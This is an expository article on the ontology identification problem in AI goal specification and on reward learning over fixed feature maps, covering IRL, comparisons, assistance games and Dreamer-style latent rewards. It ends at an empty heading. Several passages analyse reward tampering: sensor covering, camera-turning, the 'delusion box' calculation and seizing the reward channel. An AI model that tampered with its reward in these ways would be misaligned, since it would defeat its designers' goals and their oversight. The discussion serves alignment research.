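# Ontology identification and fixed feature spaces in learned reward functions

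## What is the ontology identification problem?

The ontology identification problem, in the theory of artificial intelligence, arises for programs that pursue a goal while they learn about the world. Programmers have to state the goal in some vocabulary, and the natural choice is the one the program already uses to describe its surroundings. If the program later describes its surroundings differently, the terms of the goal may refer to nothing, or to the wrong thing. A solution would find what a goal refers to in a description of the world whose form nobody knew in advance, and keep track of it as the description changes.

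"Ontology" here means the way a particular system represents reality, as in computer science, rather than the philosophical study of what exists. Pärnpuu explains this usage in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, and credits the first definition of the problem to Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a short paper from the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI returned to the problem in 2014 and 2015, in the reports that set out its research agenda.

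### The basic terms

An agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. At each moment, the flat it cleans is in some state, which includes the robot's position, its battery charge and where dust lies on the floor. The robot has no direct access to this state. It receives observations, which are readings from its bumper, wheels and dust sensor, and takes actions such as turning or driving forward.

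The robot builds a world model from its observations. A world model is the part of an agent that represents its environment and predicts the effects of its actions. Suppose the model is a grid of small squares, each free or blocked and each clean or dusty. The model's ontology, meaning the kinds of objects, states and variables it uses to describe the world, then consists of squares with two properties each. It does not include rooms or furniture. De Blanc uses a formal version of such a model, with a finite set of hidden states that the agent has to infer. At every time step, the model takes in an action, moves to a new hidden state with some probability, and outputs an observation whose probability depends only on that state.

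A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If O₀ is the set of states in the agent's initial ontology, the utility function is a map U: O₀ → ℝ. For the vacuum cleaner, U(s) could be the number of clean squares in state s. The agent calculates each action's expected utility by summing U(s) over all states s, with each term weighted by the probability that the action leads to s, and takes the action with the highest total.

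A reward function also produces numbers, but it does so at each step, and the agent tries to maximize their sum. In a well-known formal setting due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, the reward arrives through the agent's senses. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes each observation in this setting as a pair (o, r), where r is a reward between 0 and 1 and o is everything else the agent perceives. The agent's score is the sum of the r's. In other settings, a program computes the reward from the state. The property of either kind of function that matters for ontology identification is its domain, the set of things to which it can assign a number.

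Now suppose a software update replaces the vacuum cleaner's grid with a map of rooms and furniture. The new model has its own set of states, O₁, and U is undefined on all of them because it counts squares and the new model has none. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, meaning that the agent's goal is not well defined in its new ontology. His example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a set temperature, which it computes from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it has no obvious way to rate a state. Rebinding is the process of redefining a goal's terms so that they refer to the intended things in the new ontology. De Blanc proposed automating it by computing a map between the two sets of states.

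People face a similar problem. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who loses her faith but still wants to help the poor, and who must now justify that aim within a worldview that no longer contains her original reason for it. He adds that most human actions have more than one motive, so a person who loses one often keeps acting as before. An agent whose utility function has only one term has no other motive to fall back on.

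### The diamond example

The standard illustration comes from a MIRI report, *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015). Soares starts from the difficulty of writing down a goal by hand. Engineers can train a system to recognise cats in a video from labelled examples, even though nobody can write an explicit rule for doing so. Similarly, a system could perhaps learn what to value from outcomes that people have rated. Soares calls this inductive value learning, and he uses the example of diamond to show one way it could go wrong.

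Diamond is a useful example because the goal seems to need no subtle judgement. The programmers want the system to produce as much diamond as possible. They think of the world in terms of atoms, so they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms in it that have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. The system has to find the atoms in a new outcome before it can apply what it has learned, so the programmers inspect how the world model represents atoms and hard-code a tool to identify them.

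Later the system develops a nuclear model of physics, whose primitive objects are protons, neutrons and electrons rather than atoms. The tool searches for carbon atoms and may find none, in which case every outcome that the nuclear model can describe gets the same rating. Soares predicts that the system would then do something odder than stop or act at random, because of how expected utility is calculated.

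A system of this kind spreads its belief over several hypotheses. Let p be the probability it gives to nuclear physics, and 1 − p the probability it gives to all the remaining hypotheses in which carbon atoms are still basic objects. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = p × E[U | nuclear, a] + (1 − p) × E[U | atomic, a].

If the tool finds no carbon under nuclear physics, the first term is zero for every action. The difference between two actions a and b is then

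EU(a) − EU(b) = (1 − p) × (E[U | atomic, a] − E[U | atomic, b]).

The factor 1 − p may be one in a million, but it multiplies every comparison equally and so doesn't affect which action ranks highest. The system is indifferent between all outcomes under the hypothesis it believes, so it chooses its actions entirely for their effects under hypotheses it considers almost certainly false. Soares describes these as the worlds where "fundamental carbon atoms are hiding somewhere". The system could still make elaborate and competent plans, but none of them would aim at diamond in the world it believes in. A tool that reported an error to the programmers whenever it found no atoms would do much less harm than one that returns zero without warning.

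Any chemist can see that the system should identify nuclei with six protons as the carbon atoms the programmers had in mind. The hard part is finding a general procedure that gives this answer when nobody has foreseen the particular change. Soares concludes that a classifier trained on labelled outcomes is not enough. The system also needs a method for finding, in its own world model, the things the labels referred to, and this method has to keep working when the model changes.

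Soares suggested that the methods a system uses to infer a causal model from sensory data might also infer a description of whatever the programmers labelled. When the system arrived at a better model, it could use that model to reinterpret the old training data and rebind the labels. Soares thought this approach was promising but needed new ideas before anyone could state it formally. In particular, he wanted a better theory of world models with several levels, since people seldom think about their surroundings in terms of atoms and tend to state their goals at a higher level.

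### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

*Ontology identification problem* covers the problem in more detail. It is a page on Arbital, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI started for writing on AI safety. The page has no named author, but Pärnpuu attributes it to Yudkowsky. The page splits the diamond problem into two difficulties.

Unknown substrate means that the programmers may not know what the world is ultimately made of. They can define a carbon atom as an atom whose nucleus has six protons, and a proton as an arrangement of quarks, but something undiscovered may lie beneath the quarks. A definition of diamond based on the lowest level known today could fail the same way the atomic definition did.

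Unknown representation means that the programmers may know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the agent's model. Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power, which considers every computer program that could be generating its observations. The programmers can interpret such a program's output, which is a prediction of observations such as the next bits from a webcam, but not its internal workings. The program might contain a model of the world that is accurate to the atom, in a format that nobody knows how to read. The programmers could restrict the agent to hypotheses made of classical atoms, so that a fixed rule can always count the diamonds, but such an agent behaves strangely if physics turns out to be different.

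Arbital argues that unknown representation should cause trouble long before any machine overturns the physics of its day, as in the nuclear physics story. A realistic agent would lack the computing power to model an aeroplane atom by atom. It would instead use a map with several levels, with wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and revise this map whenever it found a more efficient way to compute. The agent is likely to discover an efficient way to represent diamonds much earlier than it discovers what diamonds are made of, and the earlier discovery can break the programmers' tool just as thoroughly. The vacuum cleaner, for example, changed maps because the new one was more useful, although nothing in the flat had changed and the old grid contained no errors. If this argument is right, the problem requires only a system that keeps revising its world model after people have attached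 a goal to it.

Rebinding can also raise questions that no fact settles. Some carbon nuclei have six neutrons and others have eight. Programmers who know only of atoms cannot have specified whether both kinds count towards diamond, because their ontology doesn't include neutrons. The answer hardly matters for diamond, but Arbital compares the question to whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of a being that people should care about a great deal. Once people learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them, any new definition of "person" in terms of those parts will either include chimpanzees or exclude them. The system could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model, and "programmer" may also need rebinding.

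An anonymous commenter on the Arbital page disputes much of this. The commenter argues that in serious proposals the system learns from its perceptions what "programmer" means, rather than having words attached to parts of a ready-made ontology, and that whatever mechanism learned the meaning the first time can learn it again under the new physics. On this view, the difficulty arises largely from the diamond example, which is so simple that people are tempted to specify a model of the world by hand. Six months later the commenter still thought the objection serious and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached it independently, but granted that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem.

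The objection succeeds against the hard-coded tool. It is weaker against Soares, who had already suggested relearning the referents from the original data and asked how this would work. The learning mechanism has to use perceptions to infer the things behind them, and the commenter does not describe a mechanism that can do this.

### What should the labels describe?

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's technical agenda, poses the problem in general form. Given goals in some ontology and a world model, how can one find the ontology of the goals in the model, and which types of world model allow this? In the paper's discussion of learning values from examples, the problem becomes a dilemma about the training labels.

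The labels could describe states of the agent's world model. For the vacuum cleaner, the programmers would mark certain patterns of squares as good and others as bad. Soares and Fallenstein call this brittle if the model's ontology is liable to change. The labelled grids would be useless after the update.

Alternatively, the programmers could label observations, marking camera images of the floor as good or bad. The images would keep the same format even if the agent's world model changed. But the agent would have to learn how the labels on the images map onto objects in its world model before it could learn to classify outcomes, and learning that mapping is again ontology identification. Soares and Fallenstein thought that algorithms able to do both would probably require better methods for building multi-level world models from sense data.

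A designer might try to avoid the mapping by defining the goal as a function of the agent's observations. As de Blanc points out, the set of possible percept sequences does not change when the ontology does, so an agent like AIXI, which maximises a reward it perceives, never has an ontological crisis. He rejects this approach because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders want. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for low readings on its dust sensor does as well by covering the sensor as by cleaning the floor. Soares expects a sufficiently intelligent system to behave as intended only until it gains decisive control over its reward channel. A robot that cannot reach its own sensor poses no such danger, so the risk of this approach grows with the agent's abilities.

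Soares and Fallenstein then consider whether the agent could learn goals from a model of the people it works for. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the best-known technique of this sort, infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is aimed at that reward. They judge such techniques a good start that leaves many questions unanswered. They describe the reward in IRL as a function of observations, which puts it on the observation side of the dilemma. They also ask how an agent could extract a person's preferences from its model of that person when the model may become arbitrarily accurate and may come to represent the person as one part of a larger world. A method that infers preferences from a crude model of someone could lose them in a better one, much as the diamond tool lost its atoms. Their judgement of IRL is a single sentence, unsupported by an experiment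 or an analysis of any particular algorithm, so it is an informed opinion about a young technique.

Reward learning in practice usually takes an option that the dilemma leaves out. Engineers choose a feature map, φ, that turns each state or stretch of behaviour into a list of numbers. For the vacuum cleaner, the list might hold the area cleaned, the energy used and the number of collisions. An algorithm then fits a reward to human demonstrations or judgements using only these numbers, and φ stays fixed. Pärnpuu observed in 2016 that working systems avoided the ontology identification problem in a similar way, because programmers either kept the underlying structure static or controlled how it changed. Even Arbital allows that an AI with known algorithms and a stable representation might escape the problem in practice. But someone still has to choose the features, and something still has to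 compute them from the system's current representation of the world. Does fixing the features over which a reward is learned remove the ontology identification problem, or does the problem return in the features?

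## How is a reward learned over a given set of features?

The standard way to build a reward from a fixed feature map is to give each feature a weight and add up the results. With k features, φ(s) = (φ₁(s), …, φₖ(s)), and the reward of a state s is

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Each weight is a number that sets how much one unit of its feature adds to the reward, or subtracts from it if the weight is negative. The designers choose the features φ, and a learning algorithm learns only the weights w.

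Suppose a robot delivers packages in an office, and its designers score each route by two features, the total number of packages delivered and the total number of vases broken. On route A, the robot delivers three packages and breaks nothing, so φ(A) = (3, 0). On route B, it cuts through the lobby, delivers four packages and breaks one vase, so φ(B) = (4, 1). With weights w = (1, −3), route A has a reward of 3 and route B has a reward of 4 − 3 = 1.

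Designers could pick the weights themselves, but this is difficult. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss highway driving, where a driver wants to keep a safe distance, stay away from pedestrians, hold a reasonable speed and perhaps keep to the middle lane. They can drive competently, but they do not believe they could specify exactly how to weigh these goals against each other. In their experience, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. They propose learning the trade-off from a person who drives well. In a footnote, they remark that the true reward in driving is perhaps "our personal happiness", and that the practical problem is to express happiness as a function of the states. Their method leaves that problem to the designers, who deal with it when they choose the features.

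### Inverse reinforcement learning

An evaluator is a person whose demonstrations, comparisons or ratings train the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a model of the evaluator's situation, usually a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy that collects the most of a given reward, while IRL infers the reward from a policy or from recordings of someone following it.

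Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) gives three algorithms for learning a reward. The first finds a separate reward for each state when there are few enough states to list. The second approximates the reward by a weighted sum of features, and works even if the state space is infinite. Both require the entire policy. The third needs only a limited number of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), which are normally all that anyone has of a human evaluator. It also uses feature functions, as explained in The Gradient's introduction to the subject, *Learning from humans*.

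The evaluator's behaviour constrains the weights. Suppose a porter who knows the building could take either route and takes A. If A is the better choice, then 3w₁ > 4w₁ + w₂, so w₂ < −w₁. Assuming that deliveries have positive value, a broken vase must lower the reward by more than a delivery raises it. Many weights satisfy this constraint, including (1, −3), so Ng and Russell chose the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. The resulting problem is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

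### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng found a way for a system to do about as well as the evaluator without ever learning which weights are right. They define the feature expectations of a policy π as the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy π has expected total reward w·μ(π), where μ(π) is its vector of feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore equally good under every w. A robot that matches the porter's average deliveries and breakages gets the same expected total reward as the porter, however much the porter cares about vases.

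The algorithm works towards such a match in steps:

1. Estimate the evaluator's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the demonstrations, and start with a random policy.
2. Find the weights, with w no longer than 1 as a vector, under which the evaluator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, t.
3. Stop if t is no larger than a chosen tolerance, ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

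At the end, the designers can inspect the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the system can draw a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature expectations within ε of the evaluator's. If w\* stands for the evaluator's true weights, and they too have length at most 1, the difference in expected reward is

|w\*·μ(π) − w\*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w\*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

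Abbeel and Ng also worked out how many demonstrations are enough. To come within ε of the evaluator with probability at least 1 − δ, a system needs no more than about

m = 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

recorded trajectories. The number of states does not appear in this expression, but the number of features does. With a short list of features, a system can learn from few demonstrations even in an enormous environment.

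The guarantee assumes that the true reward is exactly w\*·φ(s) for some w\*. Suppose instead that it is w\*·φ(s) + r(s), where the features cannot express r(s). Abbeel and Ng show that the system then falls short of the evaluator by at most an amount proportional to the maximum of |r(s)|. They call this a graceful degradation, which is fair if r is small, but the algorithm cannot estimate r. It stops when the feature expectations match, and they will match whether or not the evaluator also cared about other things, so a successful run is not evidence that the feature list is complete.

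They tested the method in a driving simulator with 15 features. Five recorded the car's lane, counting off-road on either side as a lane, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which included avoiding collisions and hitting as many cars as possible. The learned policy reproduced the style in every case. They could judge this only by eye and from feature counts, because there was no true reward to compare against. The rewards learned for the careful and destructive styles used the same features φ and differed only in the weights w. For example, the weight on collisions was about −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the destructive one.

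The approach has also worked on real hardware. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known project in which researchers used IRL to learn an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used the learned reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

People do not always take the best route, even by their own standards, and a method that assumes perfect behaviour handles their mistakes poorly. Matching feature expectations also leaves open how often the system should take each route, because many mixtures of routes produce the same averages. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) addresses both problems by choosing a probability distribution over routes. Among all the distributions that match the evaluator's average feature counts, it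 selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. This distribution favours some routes over others only as far as the match requires.

When actions have predictable results, the probability of a route ζ is

P(ζ) = exp(w·φ(ζ)) / Z,

where φ(ζ) is the route's feature totals and Z is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all possible routes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. Bad routes become improbable without becoming impossible, so an occasional mistake by the evaluator does not contradict the model.

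The algorithm finds the weights w that make the recorded routes as probable as possible. It compares the average feature counts in the recordings with the averages predicted under the current weights, and moves w in the direction of the difference. If real drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. The algorithm stops when the two sets of averages agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies here, again assuming that the reward is linear in the features.

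Ziebart and colleagues applied this to satellite positioning data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They described each route with 22 counts, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that predicted the fastest route reached 72%.

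Ziebart and colleagues assume that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance costs. None of these is among the model's 22 features, which describe only roads and turns. A high penalty on left turns might reflect delay, danger or annoyance, and the model has no variable to distinguish them. This doesn't hurt route prediction in Pittsburgh, where the roads change little between trips. But the weights apply to road features the designers chose, so they reflect what the drivers wanted only indirectly.

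A later variant of the method handles actions with random outcomes more carefully. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called this variant the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### Learning from comparisons

An evaluator must be able to do a task to demonstrate it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. One way to collect such judgements is to show an evaluator two trajectories and ask which is better.

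The usual formula for turning these answers into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives the probability that the evaluator prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

This is the maximum-entropy formula for two routes. With w = (1, −3), the delivery robot's routes have rewards of 3 and 1, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Under this model, the evaluator picks the worse route about one time in eight.

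To learn w, the algorithm runs this calculation backwards. The difference in reward between the two routes is w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) = −(w₁ + w₂). If evaluators choose A 88% of the time, the difference must be about 2, so w₁ + w₂ is about −2. Finding the individual weights requires another comparison. Suppose that on route C the robot delivers two packages and breaks nothing, so φ(C) = (2, 0). The difference in reward between A and C is w₁. If evaluators choose A over C 73% of the time, w₁ must be about 1, so w₂ is about −3. Further answers would make these estimates more precise.

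Suppose that on route D the robot delivers three packages, breaks nothing, and drives over a pale carpet with muddy wheels. The evaluators choose A over D every time. The feature map gives φ(D) = (3, 0), exactly as for A, so the difference in reward is w·(0, 0) = 0 for every w, and the predicted probability that they choose A is always 0.5. Each answer changes the weights by an amount proportional to φ(A) − φ(D), which is zero, so even a thousand unanimous answers leave the weights unchanged. The learned reward still gives the robot no reason to avoid staining the carpet. Demonstrations would not help either, because a porter who walks around the carpet produces the same feature counts as one who walks across it.

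An engineer who looked at the answers would notice that the model gives each option a 50% probability where people all choose the same one, and could add a feature for stains. The learning algorithm cannot add a feature because it can only change w.

### Assistance games

In the methods so far, the system settles on one set of weights and then acts on it. A system that remained uncertain about the reward might cope better with an incomplete description of what people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this idea as a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now also call this kind of game an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, each player's action and a parameter θ. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only the set Θ of its possible values and a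 prior probability distribution over them. Because the reward is shared, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it.

In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The reward for making p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items in total. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely, and sees the human make two paperclips. If it assumes that the human simply made the most valuable items, it concludes that θ is above ½ and estimates it at ¾, so it makes 90 paperclips.

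This would be a mistake if θ were 0.52, because the human would value 90 paperclips at 46.8 and the mixed batch at 50. The human could make one item of each kind, at a tiny loss, to signal that the two are worth nearly the same, provided that the robot understood the signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that behaving as if the robot were absent is not always the best way to teach it. A robot in such a game can also act in order to learn, which passive IRL does not allow.

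All this communication is about a single number, θ. If the human also dislikes the noise of the paperclip machine, no value of θ can represent that, because every reward in the family depends only on how many items of each kind the players make. A reward that involves noise is outside the family, so it starts with zero probability, and updating by Bayes' rule can never raise it. When the human winces at the machine, the robot can only treat this as evidence about the human's preferences over paperclips and staples, or ignore it.

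The formal definition does not require the family to be so small. Designers could choose a far larger Θ that covers noise, carpets and much else, but they would still have to write it down before the game began. There has also been a practical reason to keep it small. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) explain that the earlier way of solving these games had to search a set of actions that grew exponentially with the number of reward parameters considered. Their method reduces the computation by an exponential factor and can handle larger families, though the designers still choose the family.

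### The designers' part of the work

Soares and Fallenstein asked how to locate the terms of a goal inside a world model. The delivery robot's designers answered that question for "package" and "vase" when they wrote the program for φ. They decided which concepts the reward would use, and how to compute each one from a state, before learning started. φ therefore contains the ontology of the learned reward, and these methods assume an answer to the identification question instead of providing one. These methods also use the same φ to describe what the evaluator was pursuing and to score the robot, so they do not distinguish the person's ontology from the machine's.

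How hard φ is to compute depends on the setting. In a driving simulator it is easy, because the program already stores the position of every car. In their taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues took the features from a database of roads, but they needed a statistical filter to infer which road each taxi was on from sparse position readings. A real delivery robot would need to detect vases in camera images, and the detector's accuracy would limit the accuracy of the reward.

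The division of labour in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where people supply the features and the algorithm learns a reward over them, has lasted. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the features in several early papers as "hand selected". Ten years later, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) says that standard IRL typically takes the features as given.

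Abbeel and Ng point out that the assumption becomes very weak if the list of features is rich enough. In the extreme, designers could include a separate feature for every combination of state and action, and a weighted sum could then express any reward over those states and actions. The reward would still be limited by what the states record. If a state records only where the packages are and which vases are whole, then a clean carpet and a stained one are the same state, and no reward can give them different values.

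The longer list would also make learning slower, since the number of demonstrations in Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k. In another of their experiments, an agent moved around a grid of 16,384 squares grouped into 64 blocks, with one feature for each block. The algorithm needed few demonstrations, and even fewer when they told it in advance which blocks carried reward. Much of the speed of these methods comes from what the designers already knew when they chose φ.

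Shehab and colleagues instead have an algorithm find the features. Their method takes an evaluator's policy and searches for the smallest set of features whose weighted sums can explain that policy, even if the weights change over time. Each feature is a column of numbers with one entry for every combination of state and action. The designers don't have to think of features by hand, but they still have to list the states.

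## What happens to a fixed feature map when the world model changes?

A fixed feature map φ is a fixed rule, but its input could be the robot's sensor data, variables the designers defined, or the latent variables of the robot's world model, which the model infers from observations. A change to the world model has different consequences in each case.

### Sensor data

The delivery robot's designers could compute φ directly from camera images, using one program to count packages on desks and another to count broken vases. Updating the world model doesn't change the format of the images, but replacing the camera might. De Blanc treats the set of possible sensor readings as a fixed property of the agent's body and leaves open what should happen if someone replaces a sensor.

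The drawback is the same one that leads de Blanc and Soares to reject rewards over observations: the robot gains as much by turning its camera away from a broken vase as by not breaking one. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau quantified this argument using an imagined "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Hibbard (2012) restates their reasoning in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent would earn r on average without the box, and that it assigns probability p to the box existing. Using the box is worth at least p, since a working box always delivers the maximum reward. Leaving it alone is worth at most rp + (1 − p). The box is therefore the better choice once p > 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5. If the box exists, an agent that explores can become almost certain that it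 does.

Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. But they hold no matter how the agent predicts its observations, so a better world model would not help.

### Utilities defined on a learned model

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its whole history of observations and actions, and then computes utility from the states of that model. It may not know which states occurred, so it averages over the possibilities:

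u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

Here h is the history, q is the most probable model, and the sum runs over every sequence z of internal states that q could have passed through.

He illustrates this with a tiny world of three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The next value of s follows a rule based on r and v with 99% probability, and is the opposite otherwise. The agent normally observes s and v but never r. It can switch on a delusion box to replace both observations with values it chooses. Its utility is 1 when its action matches r, and 0 otherwise.

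An agent that keeps watching always knows r, because it saw the same value in s one step earlier. If it switches on the box, it has to extrapolate from its last accurate observation, and the 1% chance of a reversal at each step makes its guesses steadily worse. Hibbard proves that the agent leaves the box off. His general idea is that an agent can only score well on a fact about the world by finding out what it is. He allows one exception, a perfectly predictable world, where an agent that had learned the rules would have no further reason to look. He argues from examples and does not claim a proof for any broad class of agents.

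The programmers have to write this utility function before the model exists, so they can supply only a description, such as "the variable that is not observed" or, for a realistic goal, the name, address and photographs of a person whose health matters. The agent must find something in its learned model that fits the description. Hibbard assumes a matching algorithm is available, but grants that it may find no match, or several, and that the match may change as the agent keeps learning. His proposal removes the incentive for self-delusion, but it cannot run without a solution to the ontology identification problem.

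In Hibbard's toy world, the agent's goal depends on which variable in the learned model matches the goal's description. If the model stored the opposite of r and reversed it wherever a prediction required r, its predictions would be identical. But the description "the variable that is not observed" would pick out the reversed variable, and the agent would maximise its utility by getting r wrong at every step. Hibbard's agent avoids this because it prefers short programs, and each reversal makes the program longer. Hibbard adopted this preference to improve prediction, but it also determines what the goal means. An agent without this preference, or one that found a shorter program with different variables, could end up with a different goal.

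### Variables fixed by the designers

Designers could avoid matching by requiring the world model to use variables they have chosen, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator. Arbital describes an extreme version of this approach, in which AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, considers only universes made of classical atoms.

In each hypothetical universe, an object of type 6 represents a carbon atom and is followed by a list of the atoms it is bound to. A one-line program can count the diamond in any future the agent considers by looking for 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s. Arbital sets two difficulties aside. Classical physics gets some everyday phenomena wrong, so the programmers add ad hoc rules that reproduce everything they have observed so far. A description of the atoms also doesn't specify where the agent is or what it perceives, so the programmers supply a function that converts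 simulated light falling on a simulated webcam into webcam data. The agent then updates its probabilities based on what it sees and takes the action with the highest expected amount of diamond.

Suppose this agent is placed in the real world and reads about quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses contains a quantum field, and it cannot add one. In the simplest atomic universe that fits the evidence, an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent therefore concludes that the laboratories and diamonds it sees on the webcam are simulated and contain no atoms of type 6. The only carbon it can count is in the outer universe that houses the computer, so it chooses its actions for their effects there. Arbital does not predict what it would do.

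The agent in Soares's diamond story had a correct nuclear hypothesis but assigned zero value to every outcome under it. Arbital points out that an agent which values all nuclear universes equally behaves exactly like one which assigns them zero probability. Restricting the world model to the designers' variables therefore fails in the same way as letting the model develop beyond them.

No real system could search hypotheses that include a computer the size of a universe, so a practical failure would be more modest. Suppose the delivery robot's model allows only rooms, people, packages and vases, and the company installs a mirrored wall. The model's best explanation for the camera images is a second room behind the glass, with its own row of vases. The robot might slow down near the wall to protect vases that do not exist. Its feature map still works as the designers specified, but its input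 is wrong because the model cannot represent a reflection.

### Predicting in one ontology and evaluating in another

A natural compromise is to let the agent predict with the best model it can find but keep assigning value in its original ontology. People arguably do something similar when they learn that a table is mostly empty space and still care about tables.

To keep using a reward function R defined on the old model's states, O₀, the agent needs a translation T from the new model's states, O₁, to O₀. It predicts a state s in the new model, translates it, and computes the reward R(T(s)). De Blanc sets up the problem this way and lets T return a probability for each old state, because a new state may not correspond neatly to a single old one.

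The compromise is attractive because the reward stays defined in the designers' concepts. However, someone or something has to produce T, and produce it again after each major revision of the model. For the diamond agent, T would have to map a nucleus with six protons to a carbon atom, which is the rebinding problem the agent was supposed to avoid. T also has to give an output for states that the old ontology cannot describe. And it must be accurate in unusual states, because the agent searches for actions that make R(T(s)) high and will favour any state that T wrongly maps to one with a lot of diamond.

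In reward learning, T is usually a detector, like the one the delivery robot needs for vases, and some features are much harder to detect than vases. Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, give the example of a robot that digs up lunar soil. In simulation, a program can calculate the reward from the positions and velocities of millions of grains. On the Moon, nothing measures them, and estimating how much soil the robot has moved or how much dust it has thrown up would be difficult and unreliable.

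Outside a simulator, a robot has to compute any variable its designers define from its sensor readings, including anything people tell it, or from what its world model infers from those readings. A detector that uses raw images leaves the robot with a reason to fool its camera, while one that uses the world model depends on how that model represents things.

### The agent's own latent variables

Many current agents compute rewards from the latent variables of their world models. The best known are the Dreamer family. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. An encoder compresses each observation into a latent state z, and a second component keeps a running summary h of past events. A small neural network, the reward head, predicts the reward from h and z. The world model can then generate imagined sequences of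 latent states for training. The reward head scores these states, and an actor (the network that chooses actions) learns to reach the ones with high scores.

Nobody chooses what each latent variable stands for. Training adjusts the whole network to reconstruct observations and to predict rewards and whether an episode will continue. Many different sets of latent variables can do this equally well.

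For example, a world model might have two latent variables and a linear reward head with weights w = (1, 0). The head gives a state with z = (2, 1) a reward of 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2. If engineers retrain the world model on new data but leave the head unchanged, the latent space might rotate by 90 degrees, so that the same state now has z = (−1, 2). If the rest of the model has rotated to match, it reconstructs the same images and predicts the same future as before. But the old head now gives the state a reward of 1 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −1, even though neither the world nor the model's predictions have changed.

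In the new coordinates, the head (0, 1) gives the original rewards. If the engineers kept two labelled states whose latent vectors do not lie on the same line through the origin, they could easily find this head by encoding those states again and solving for the weights. Without labels, they would need to know how the old and new coordinates correspond.

A rotation is the simplest case to calculate. DreamerV3's z is a list of categories rather than a point in a plane, so the equivalent change would be to swap the category names. Its summary h is an ordinary list of numbers.

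### Do latent spaces drift in practice?

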